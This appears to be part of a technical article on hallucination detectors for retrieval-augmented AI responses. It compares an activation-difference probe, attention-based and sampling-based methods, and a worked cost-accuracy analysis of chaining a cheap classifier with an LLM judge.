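Checking whether a response's numbers and nouns appear in the source should catch wrong names and dates better than wrong relations. In RAGTruth's example of an illness that affected 95 passengers and five crew, the response "100 passengers and 5 crew" is wrong even though all its numbers and nouns appear in the source.

### Probes of internal states

*CORTEX* describes a probe that runs an open model over the same response twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without, and subtracts one set of internal activations from the other at each token. The difference should be larger for words that rely on the documents than for invented ones. It is small for some supported words because they follow from earlier parts of the response, so the probe also accounts for how each token depends on earlier ones. Finally, it smooths the scores, since hallucinated words usually come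 in runs.

The probe's ROC-AUC for whole responses on RAGTruth's questions is 0.89 to 0.91, depending on which open model analyzes them. That is close to GPT-5.4-mini's 0.888 and below the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's 0.935. Because the open model is separate from the one that wrote the response, the probe also works on responses from closed models. But training it requires labels for individual words, which few datasets have.

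Detectors can run out of memory on long contexts. Chen and colleagues tried ReDeEP, a probe that stores the attention between every pair of tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the memory it needs. On TRIVIA+, between 14% and 22% of test responses didn't fit on a graphics card with 95 GB of memory. ReDeEP's F1 was about 0.53, barely above the 0.52 from flagging everything.

SelfCheckGPT doesn't use the model's internal states, but it needs extra responses to every question. Chen and colleagues used three, and Yu and colleagues used ten. *RAGognizer* lists semantic entropy and EigenScore as other detectors that need extra responses. These responses help little if the model keeps making the same mistake. On RAGTruth's questions, SelfCheckGPT's ROC-AUC was under 0.59 with both models that Chen and colleagues tried.

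### Combining a cheap detector with an expensive one

A builder doesn't have to choose only one detector. Suppose a small classifier, with its threshold set low, has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. It passes anything that looks clean and sends the rest to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. If 9% of responses are hallucinated and the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

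| | Judge alone | Classifier, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge checks | 100% | 36% |
| Hallucinations caught | 85% | 81% |
| Precision | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The combination costs much less and raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses about four more hallucinations in every hundred. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so precision would rise less than this. The builder should run the pair as a single detector on natural test responses, because the separate scores don't show how often both are wrong on the same response.
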